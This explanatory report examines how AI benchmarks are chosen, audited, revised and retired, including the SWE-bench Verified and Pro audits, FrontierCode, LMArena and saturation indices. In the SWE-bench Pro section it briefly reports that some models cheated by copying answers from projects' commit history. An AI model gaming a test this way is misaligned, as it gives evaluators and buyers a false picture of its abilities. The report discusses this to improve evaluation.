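In most areas, then, researchers built plenty of datasets for their own problem but mostly used datasets built for other problems. Image generation was an extreme case, where only 7.49% of papers used a dataset designed for generating images. This is better evidence of lock-in than the Gini figures because it shows that alternatives existed, though not that they were better. A small dataset built for the problem may be a poor test, and a borrowed one may have new labels that suit its new purpose. Koch and colleagues could not distinguish datasets adapted in this way from those reused unchanged.

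Use was also concentrated in datasets from a few institutions. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses, and the Gini coefficient across institutions had passed 0.80. In an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch said that most of these institutions owed their share to one or two datasets.

Much of this has innocent causes. Large datasets can cost millions of dollars, and few organisations have medical records or recordings from self-driving cars. Researchers also need to concentrate on a test for a while to find out whether it is any good. But Koch also described a social cause that closely fits Arthur's model. A researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but still need to use a widely recognised one for the paper to seem legitimate. Koch stressed that the study measured a risk and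 did not examine whether concentration was distorting research.

### What the chosen tests favour

Dehghani and colleagues came closer to that question by asking how much the winner depends on the choice of tasks, a dependence they call the "benchmark lottery". They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and ranked the models again on smaller selections of its eight tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top threes.

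Many of the 55 models were variations on one design, the Transformer, so their scores were probably close and a small change could reorder them. The order matters more to a researcher whose publication depends on coming first than to someone who wants a good model. Newer work on AI agents suggests that careful selection of tasks can also reduce the problem. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares rankings on part of a benchmark with rankings on the whole, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is identical. Random selections did reasonably well on average, but the worst had a correlation of −0.19. Selections of medium-difficulty tasks stayed above 0.87 wherever a benchmark had enough such tasks.

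The choice of tasks can also favour a family of methods. Dehghani and colleagues counted eight GLUE tasks, seven of which required a model to relate two or more pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Transformers are well suited to this because they can compare every word in one sentence with every word in the other. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that researchers might have put more work into different designs if the benchmark had used other, equally reasonable tasks.

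*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews, archives and computational analysis to make a similar argument about AI research as a whole. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers judged one another's work mainly through peer review and theoretical debate, and rival schools could not agree on what counted as progress. After several disappointments, US government funders introduced benchmarking, which defined progress as accuracy on example data. This let researchers settle arguments quickly, and specialists in statistics joined the field. But a method got no credit for being easy to explain or cheap to run.

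When larger datasets and faster chips arrived, researchers found they could reliably raise accuracy by building bigger neural networks, an approach known as deep learning. The 2025 review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* lists support vector machines and Bayesian networks among the methods that faded after about 2014. It quotes Koch and Peterson's explanation that "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

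Koch and Peterson accept much of the argument that deep learning won because it worked better, since they credit benchmarking with much of AI's most dramatic progress. They also give a large role to investment by technology companies. Benchmarks had also helped deep learning when it was still outside the mainstream. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that many colleagues looked down on deep learning until it produced striking results on ImageNet, a test they already understood.

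Yet neural networks lost to support vector machines on the benchmarks of around 2000, as Lotfi and colleagues point out. Neural networks won 12 years later, on a bigger dataset and with faster chips. So a shared test can be a very fair way to judge an unpopular method that already scores well, but not one that needs another ten years to do so. The narrowing that Koch and Peterson describe seems real, but benchmarks were only one cause, and nobody can rerun history without them to measure their effect.

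### Which tests developers report now

These studies mostly cover the years before chatbots became widespread. For language models, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Their subject was construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its authors say it measures. They found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from existing benchmarks, and 7.7% took all their tasks from a single earlier one. (Their recommendations give 38.2% for reuse of benchmarks and human exams together, but their results attach that number to exams and other existing sources.)

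A benchmark with a new name can therefore contain a good deal of old material, along with any errors in it. Reuse also makes contamination more likely, since older questions have had longer to get into training data. It also limits what a test can measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't reliably show how well a model handles awkward ones. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

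However, 43.3% of the benchmarks included new tasks that their authors had written by hand, and many combined old and new material. Some researchers also reuse an earlier test deliberately, in order to fix it.

The benchmarks that developers publicise look much less locked in. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. 71.9% had been published in the previous three years.

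A small core of tests recurred across the releases analysed, but none appeared in as many as half of them. AIME 2025 was the most popular, at 46.8%, followed by GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The tenth most highlighted test appeared in 24.5%. Two models now often have too few scores in common for buyers to compare them, which is almost the reverse of the problem that Koch and colleagues described.

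The two studies are not directly comparable. Koch and colleagues studied research papers, which must satisfy reviewers, while Baack and colleagues studied announcements, where a company can pick whatever makes its model look good. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, the longer documents in which developers report test results and risks. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models. A company that writes its own test can leave the common one without the extra work of running its rivals' models, since it has no duty to do so.

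Criticism had little visible effect within the core. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published studies contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of expert-level questions. Baack and colleagues found that over 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after the report. Developers clearly did not drop the test, but this doesn't prove they cared too little about the errors, since nearly half the year was still to come when the report appeared.

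They may drop tests for other reasons. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench (a programming test) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) as "legacy" evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. These were the four most popular benchmarks of 2025 in Baack and colleagues' ranking. The legacy list also includes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the company's current index includes HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Some familiar benchmarks have therefore kept their names but changed versions.

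### The case for keeping a test

With a fixed test, researchers can compare new models even with old ones they can no longer run. But after years of use, people may have tuned their models to its particular questions. Machine learning researchers publish their test data online, although statisticians traditionally advise keeping it locked away to prevent such tuning.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much harm this had done. After almost ten years of intense use of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, they built new test sets for both, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They used the same image sources and followed the original labelling instructions, then ran old and new models on the new images. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old images, the later models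 should have lost most of their advantage on the new ones.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and the later ones kept their lead. On ImageNet, the relationship was roughly:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

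Two models that scored 80% and 70% on the old images would score about 68.6% and 57.5% on the new ones, so the better model's lead would grow slightly. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models' scores almost exactly matched the original ones.

This is strong evidence that heavy reuse had not made ImageNet unreliable for ranking models. It is weaker evidence that ImageNet measured the right thing, because the new test copied the old one's design. Hardt describes an experiment that went further, in which researchers assembled ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

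In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt tries to explain why benchmarks worked despite breaking the statisticians' rules. In his essay of the same title, he argues that rankings are a benchmark's main scientific product, because they often carry over to other datasets while the scores do not. This supports Liebowitz and Margolis's view of lock-in, since researchers lost little by staying with ImageNet if a new image test would have put the same designs on top. But a hospital or carmaker that needed to know how often a system would be wrong could lose a great deal, because the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% on very similar photographs.

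Hardt does not think the argument extends to today's language models. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), describes his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". One difficulty is that developers train models on huge collections of web text, so a model may rank higher just because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice data before testing it, but outside evaluators often lack the access to do that with a commercial model.

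The other difficulty comes from combining many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the evaluator adds up their places. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A wins. Now two weak models enter. They come last on the first two tasks but place between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B wins, although neither model has changed. Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, but tasks on which scores vary widely then count for more. Hardt writes that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive a combined ranking must be to such irrelevant changes. Developers who keep an old language-model suite for comparison may therefore not get the stable rankings that made ImageNet worth keeping.

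## Who decides when a benchmark is revised or retired?

No single body decides when AI benchmarks are revised or retired. The decision falls to whoever has a reason to make it and enough standing for others to follow. The people who publish a benchmark can issue a new version, but anyone with a copy can keep running the old one. In practice, a benchmark is retired when its best-known users stop reporting their results on it. By contrast, the REF's funding bodies can change the rules for every UK university at once.

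OpenAI often decided when coding benchmarks were revised or retired. In under two years, it rebuilt the best-known coding test, abandoned it, recommended a successor, and then withdrew the recommendation.

### SWE-bench, 2023 to 2026

A team led from Princeton University released SWE-bench in October 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults. For each task, the model receives a description of a real fault or missing feature, along with the project's code from before a programmer dealt with it, and has to change the code to resolve the problem. The changed code must pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. The old code failed the first set, and the second checks that the rest of the program still works.

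The team didn't have to write these tests because the projects' programmers already had. But the programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, so a different correct fix could fail. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some task descriptions were also too vague, and some tests failed because of the Python version or the operating system. So in 2024 OpenAI, working with the original team, had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task. In August it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

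Developers soon quoted Verified scores in most of their model announcements. OpenAI also tracked coding ability under its safety framework, so a test that rejected correct work could make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the test.

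OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The most common fault was a test that required some detail of the original fix. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which is not named in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

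The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard tasks, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If the other 418 were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier error rate estimate of 5–10%. Even 16.4% may be too low, because an audit of tasks that models fail will miss most tests that accept wrong answers.

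OpenAI also complained about contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score on the 500-task test. One of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes.

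OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each task to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's ID. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen the material, but OpenAI gave examples and no overall rate, so it is hard to say how many points the exposure added to their scores.

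On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025.

#### The successor

OpenAI had checked Pro for contamination and found less than in Verified. It doesn't seem to have audited Pro's tests, although faulty tests were half of its case against Verified and Scale had also collected Pro's tasks automatically from the histories of software projects. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, appeared the day after the announcement. On the same page, someone who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of its tasks were unsolvable. They had reported the problem to Pro's maintainers, "but there was no reply".

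Meanwhile, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI now carried out the missing audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken. Software engineers, five to a task, identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two.

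The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The Decoder reports that some models also cheated by copying the answer from a project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. The faults OpenAI found in Verified mostly lowered scores, but those in Pro could raise or lower them, which made Pro scores harder to interpret.

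The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, 135 days after the recommendation. This time OpenAI named no replacement and asked others to build tests written for the purpose by experienced programmers. One such test, FrontierCode, already existed, made by the company Cognition.

| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
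| October 2023 | Princeton-led team releases SWE-bench | |
| August 2024 | OpenAI publishes Verified | 10 months |
| September 2025 | Scale AI releases Pro | 13 months |
| 23 February 2026 | OpenAI drops Verified and recommends Pro | 5 months |
| 8 June 2026 | Cognition releases FrontierCode | 105 days |
| Mid-June 2026 | Artificial Analysis drops Pro from its coding index | About a week |
| 8 July 2026 | OpenAI retracts its recommendation of Pro | About three weeks |
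| 27 October 2026 | Cognition releases FrontierCode 2.0 | 111 days |

### Should a developer audit the test that ranks it?

OpenAI had something to gain from both withdrawals. When it abandoned Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the top score, 80.9%. OpenAI's position on Pro was worse. According to The Decoder, its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's coding index. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE test, Codex's index score rose from 65 to 76, moving it past one of Anthropic's two leading entries. OpenAI published its own criticism of Pro three weeks later, while releasing a new model.

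None of this makes the findings wrong. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because of the copying. The outside audit on LessWrong found a smaller share of bad tasks than OpenAI did, but the share was still large. The report on Verified was awkward for OpenAI, because OpenAI had chosen the 500 tasks and the first evidence of contamination came from its own model.

Few organizations besides OpenAI could have done this work. Running o3 64 times on each of 500 tasks takes 32,000 attempts, and having six engineers review each of 138 tasks takes 828 reviews before any rechecking. The Pro audit needed another 1,430. OpenAI could also read GPT-5.2's reasoning, which is how it noticed the "edit_only" case. A university group would struggle to pay for this many runs and reviews, although OpenAI says AI agents now make such faults much easier to find.

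The weakness of leaving audits to developers lies more in what they choose to examine and when. A company has the most reason to look for faults in a benchmark on which it does badly. If a benchmark is too lenient with everybody, no developer is put at a disadvantage and nobody complains. OpenAI deserves some credit for looking for lenient tests in its second audit, where the engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of Pro's tasks. But by then OpenAI had been recommending Pro for months.

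### FrontierCode and its owner

FrontierCode is close to what OpenAI asked for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, wrote 150 tasks about their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours in total, which is about three years of full-time work for one person. The maintainers also wrote the marking schemes. A model scores zero on a task if its code fails any requirement that the maintainer would insist on before accepting it. Otherwise it gets a weighted score that includes qualities such as readability.

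Cognition paid for this, and it also sells a coding agent, Devin, and its own coding models. In September 2026 it announced the latest of these models in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), reporting a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, less than a point behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Cognition was advertising its own score on a benchmark it had written, and only it held the full set of answers.

Forty-seven days later, Cognition released a harder version. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more requirements that can reduce a score to zero. The table lists some of the results, with each model at its best setting.

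| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition listed, which is reassuring about the revision. SWE-2 dropped because Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to build it, also dropped. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and by 6.2 on the new one, so the benefit of the extra training carried over. The figures therefore don't support the idea that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old version.

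Outsiders have to take much else on trust. Lu and colleagues don't plan to publish the tasks, to prevent contamination, but this also prevents the kind of audit that exposed Pro's flaws. They report an 81% improvement over other tests, but in one place they describe it as accepting fewer wrong solutions than Pro, and in another as making fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Nobody outside can check either claim without Cognition's help. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the earlier version "Not enough info".

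### Leaderboards and indexes

The operator of a leaderboard can change its rankings without changing any questions. On LMArena, which began as a university project, visitors ask their own questions and vote on answers from two anonymous models, and the votes are turned into ratings. LMArena has no fixed tasks to revise, but its operator decides which models to show, how often to show them and which ratings to publish.

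In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers including several at the AI company Cohere, criticized how LMArena used that control. The researchers found that LMArena had let some large developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the rating they liked. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received roughly a fifth of the Arena's data, which a developer can use to tune its models to voters' preferences.

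LMArena replied that any developer could test private versions and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. It also said that publishing scores for models the public couldn't use made no sense. The first argument is weak, since the chance to run 27 trials is worth far more to a company that can afford to build 27 versions. But the critics had an interest too, because LMArena also ranks Cohere's models. They could only publish their evidence, and LMArena decided which of their proposals to accept.

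Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, replaced the tests in its Open LLM Leaderboard with harder ones in June 2024, then closed the leaderboard about nine months later. Its staff worried that the tests were becoming obsolete and that developers would keep trying to raise scores that no longer mattered. Although thousands of people had submitted models, Hugging Face could close the leaderboard on its own because it paid for the computing.

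Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one Intelligence Index, so it can remove tests from the index without owning them. The index's version history lists nine versions in 2026. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the January version dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. Version 5.0, in October, removed four more, including the original Humanity's Last Exam, and added three that together carry 40% of the weight. Artificial Analysis also cut a physics test from 70 problems to 40 by removing every problem that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts.

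One of the October additions was FrontierCode 2.0, with a weight of 15%. Cognition published it on 27 October, and *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) discussed the new index by the next day, so Cognition and Artificial Analysis must have arranged the addition in advance. FrontierCode 2.0 entered the index within about a day of publication, whereas datasets took decades to enter citation indexes. This is an impressive answer to evaluation lag, but it left no time for anyone else to find faults before the test began to affect a prominent ranking. Artificial Analysis does at least run the test itself, with its own software and choice of grading model, and gives zero to any attempt in which the model looks up the solution.

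Frequent revision also makes scores harder to compare over time. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and marks a model "N/A" if it has no published score on the newer version. Even small revisions can change scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly in August after an update replaced the models that grade the answers.

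### Who can change a test, who can block a change and who pays

Academic teams still control some important benchmarks. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, working with volunteers, run Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands. In 2026 they replaced the 89-task version with one that has 66 harder tasks. SWE-2's maker had no say in the change, though it greatly lowered the model's score. According to Cognition's figures, SWE-2 led the old version with 92.8% but scored 27.3% on the new one, where GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%.

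Non-profit organisations repair tests as well as build them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI produced HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It was in use by October 2026, about 15 months after FutureHouse reported errors in the original. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a smaller repair. CAIS found faults in the software it was using to run the benchmark, contributed fixes and released its own packaged copy of the tasks.

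| Who | A decision they made | What limits them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic authors | Terminal-Bench's team moved to 66 harder tasks | Users can keep the old version | Universities, the Laude Institute, volunteers |
| Model developers | OpenAI dropped Verified | Rivals can go on reporting it | The developer |
| Data companies | Scale AI made 731 of Pro's tasks public and kept others private | Outsiders can audit the public part | Scale AI, part-owned by Meta |
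| Coding-tool companies | Cognition made FrontierCode harder | Little, while the tasks are private | Cognition |
| Leaderboard operators | Hugging Face closed its leaderboard | Users can go elsewhere | The operator or its investors |
| Index compilers | Artificial Analysis replaced four tests | Readers can ignore the index | Investors and customers |
| Non-profits | CAIS helped cut Humanity's Last Exam to 1,000 questions | Others must adopt the new version | Mostly donors |
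| Consortia | MLCommons replaced an outdated GPT-3 test in 2025 | Members must broadly agree | Member companies |
| Government institutes | NIST denies models advance access to its test data | Budgets and political direction | Taxpayers |

Of these organizations, only the MLCommons consortium gives the companies being ranked something like a veto. It runs MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Chip makers and cloud companies sit on its working groups and try to reach a consensus before each round, so a company that expects to lose from a change can object beforehand. This process is slow, but it gives members some reason to accept the result. OpenAI, Cognition and Artificial Analysis announced their decisions after making them.

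Elsewhere, the nearest thing to a veto is refusing to switch, which works only for people who can run the test themselves. Epoch AI labels Verified "Flawed" but still lists its scores. It runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Omissions like these matter little. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would change one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. But scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models read and edit the code and raised the limits on how much text they could use. So anyone running a public test can change its results considerably without the owner's permission.

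Private tests remove that freedom, and they are gaining weight in rankings. Artificial Analysis said in a statement reposted by The Code that tests with private tasks or answers made up 45% of its index in September 2026, up from 40% before that month's update. The change was meant to prevent gaming, which is a good reason after the copying on Pro. But anyone who wants to check a private test needs the cooperation of its owner, who may be selling one of the models being ranked.

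Money also affects which faults get repaired. Companies will pay for a new benchmark because it brings them attention or helps sell a product. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* discloses that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng is an investor in Artificial Analysis. LMArena raised $100 million in 2025. Answering a stranger's complaint about an old benchmark earns much less, which may be why the person who audited Pro got no reply.

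## How soon do benchmarks stop telling models apart?

MMLU separated the leading language models for about three and a half years after its release in 2020. GPQA Diamond did so for about two years, and a harder successor to GLUE came out after just one. These figures are rough because a benchmark loses its usefulness gradually. People may also keep using it for years after that, or drop it while it still works.

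To compare many benchmarks, researchers need a rule for deciding when the top scores are too close to tell the models apart. Akhtar and colleagues proposed one in a study of 60 text benchmarks, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

They started with 61 documents in which major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, reported test results between January 2022 and November 2025. These mentioned 190 benchmarks. The team kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of the documents and had public documentation, clear scoring and reasonably current scores for several models. A search through 186 highly cited papers added only two more. The team then looked for more benchmarks of underrepresented kinds, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old.

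This is a good sample of the tests that developers still use, but it doesn't represent all published tests well, because a benchmark that stopped telling models apart in 2020 and disappeared from developers' reports was unlikely to be included.

### The saturation index

For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score, *s₁*, and the fifth best, *s₅*, both as fractions. They divide the gap between them by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. With *n* questions, the formulas are:

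SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5 ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index, *S*, is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. The team calls saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 90%. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats the test as if it had only 20. The standard error is √[(0.0736 + 0.09) / 20], or about 9 percentage points. The two-point gap is 0.22 standard errors, which gives an S of about 0.95. The table shows the same calculation for these two scores on a longer test, and with the full number of questions in the formula.

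| Questions in the test | Number used in the formula | Standard error | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 (square root) | 9.0 points | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 100 (square root) | 4.0 points | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 400 | 400 (full) | 2.0 points | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (full) | 0.4 points | 4.9 | Practically 0 |

The usual standard error formula uses the full number of questions, *n*. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the square root of *n*, which they call the effective sample size, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full *n*, the largest benchmarks would have an index near zero almost regardless of their scores.

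Because of the square root, a benchmark can count as highly saturated even when its top models differ by more than chance would explain. On the 10,000-question test, the gap is almost five ordinary standard errors, far too large to attribute to the choice of questions, yet the index is still 0.78, or "high".

A better argument for the square root than the one about benchmark sizes is that the choice of questions is only one source of noise, and adding questions doesn't reduce the others. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that rewording the prompt shifts scores by around 4–5% on MMLU and about 2% on MMLU-Pro. If new wording can move a score by two points, a buyer can't conclude much from a two-point lead, even on 10,000 questions. Some allowance for this is sensible, but the exponent of 0.5 is still a judgement call.

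The count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks, 14 of them in the top category, depends heavily on that judgement. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated the calculation with the full *n*, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. Using the full *n* can only lower the index, so the count of 29 could only have fallen.

MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is one of the clearest examples of how far the saturation index might fall. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the published index is 0.92. With the full *n* it would be about 0.14, which counts as low. A formula that rates saturation as low when five models score over 98% isn't much use either, at least with these category boundaries.

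The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on the formula, but the order of the benchmarks from most to least bunched depends on it much less. That order had a correlation of 0.92 with the order under the full *n*, and the correlation was the same when the team compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth. The finding that MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam therefore doesn't depend heavily on the formula.

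### Close scores with room to improve

The index has no term for how close the scores are to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues define the ceiling as the highest score any model has reached, so the best model is always at the ceiling.

A benchmark can have a high index even when models are well short of a perfect score. On LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to avoid contamination, the top models scored around 79%, about one point apart. Its index is 0.99, higher than MATH-500's, although models had over a fifth of LiveBench still to solve. The formula contributes slightly to this result because *s*(1 − *s*) is largest at a score of 50%, so a one-point gap produces a higher index in the middle of the scale than near the top. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated, but it still belongs to the "very high" group.

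Scores on a sound benchmark can also bunch because the leading models have become about equally good. The LMArena leaderboard, now called Arena, offers a partial check on this because its vote-based ratings have no maximum. Stanford HAI reports that the top four companies' best models were roughly 97 rating points apart in the previous year's report and 22 apart in March 2026. Under the usual rating formula, a 97-point lead means that voters prefer the leader about 64% of the time, and a 22-point lead means about 53%.

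This suggests that some of the bunching on fixed tests reflects real convergence between models. The evidence is weaker than it looks because, although Arena ratings have no maximum, voters may also have trouble judging between two very good answers.

### Which benchmarks wore out

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but this simple trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% of those over five. The average saturation index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, the difference between 42.9% and 54.5% would amount to two or three benchmarks.

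Over two-fifths of the young benchmarks had bunched scores within two years. But some of these benchmarks reuse old questions. The 60 include at least four translated or corrected versions of MMLU, whose questions were written years before these versions were released, so models could be expected to do well on them from the first day. Others may be like LiveBench, where scores are close together but still well below the maximum.

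These percentages also don't show how long benchmarks take to saturate, because they were measured at a single point in time. A six-year-old benchmark that counts as saturated may have become saturated last month or five years ago.

The team also ran a regression to estimate the effect of each benchmark property while holding the others constant. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the team fitted nine kinds of property to only 60 benchmarks.

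The finding about size also follows partly from how the index is defined. The formula includes the number of questions, so a longer test gets a lower index even when the scores are identical, as the 400-question and 10,000-question examples show. The regression is therefore not independent evidence for writing longer tests, though the advice is still sound because more questions reduce sampling error.

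Several other properties made no reliable difference:

| Comparison | Benchmarks in each group | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Public or private test data | 56 and 4 | Very little, with four private benchmarks |
| Fixed choices or open answers | 28 and 31 | Fairly well, since the groups were of similar age |
| Questions built from templates or written freely | 14 and 46 | Moderately, since one group is small |
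| English only or multilingual | 44 and 16 | Less well, since the multilingual ones were 16 months younger on average |

The result for private data has attracted attention because it contradicts common advice. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list it under "Myth Busting" and write that private test sets have "no protective effect" once the general character of the questions is known. Four benchmarks are too few to support that claim. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

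Keeping a benchmark private probably helps only a little with saturation. It guards against contamination, but models can still get better at the subject, so even a private test of school algebra would eventually stop distinguishing between them.

Expert authorship seemed to help more. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard as tests that remained unsaturated after long exposure. An effect of authorship is plausible because experts can write harder questions than crowdworkers. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average, and with so few benchmarks it is hard to separate the effect of authorship from that of age.

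Heavily cited benchmarks had higher indexes, but once the team accounted for age, the link was weak and no longer significant. Little-known benchmarks seem to age at about the same rate as famous ones, perhaps because models improve at the underlying skill whether or not anyone is targeting that test.

### The record up to 2022

Researchers need scores over time, not just a snapshot, to tell whether a flat benchmark will stay flat. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles such scores for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. The data came from Papers With Code, the catalogue Koch and colleagues also used to study dataset use.

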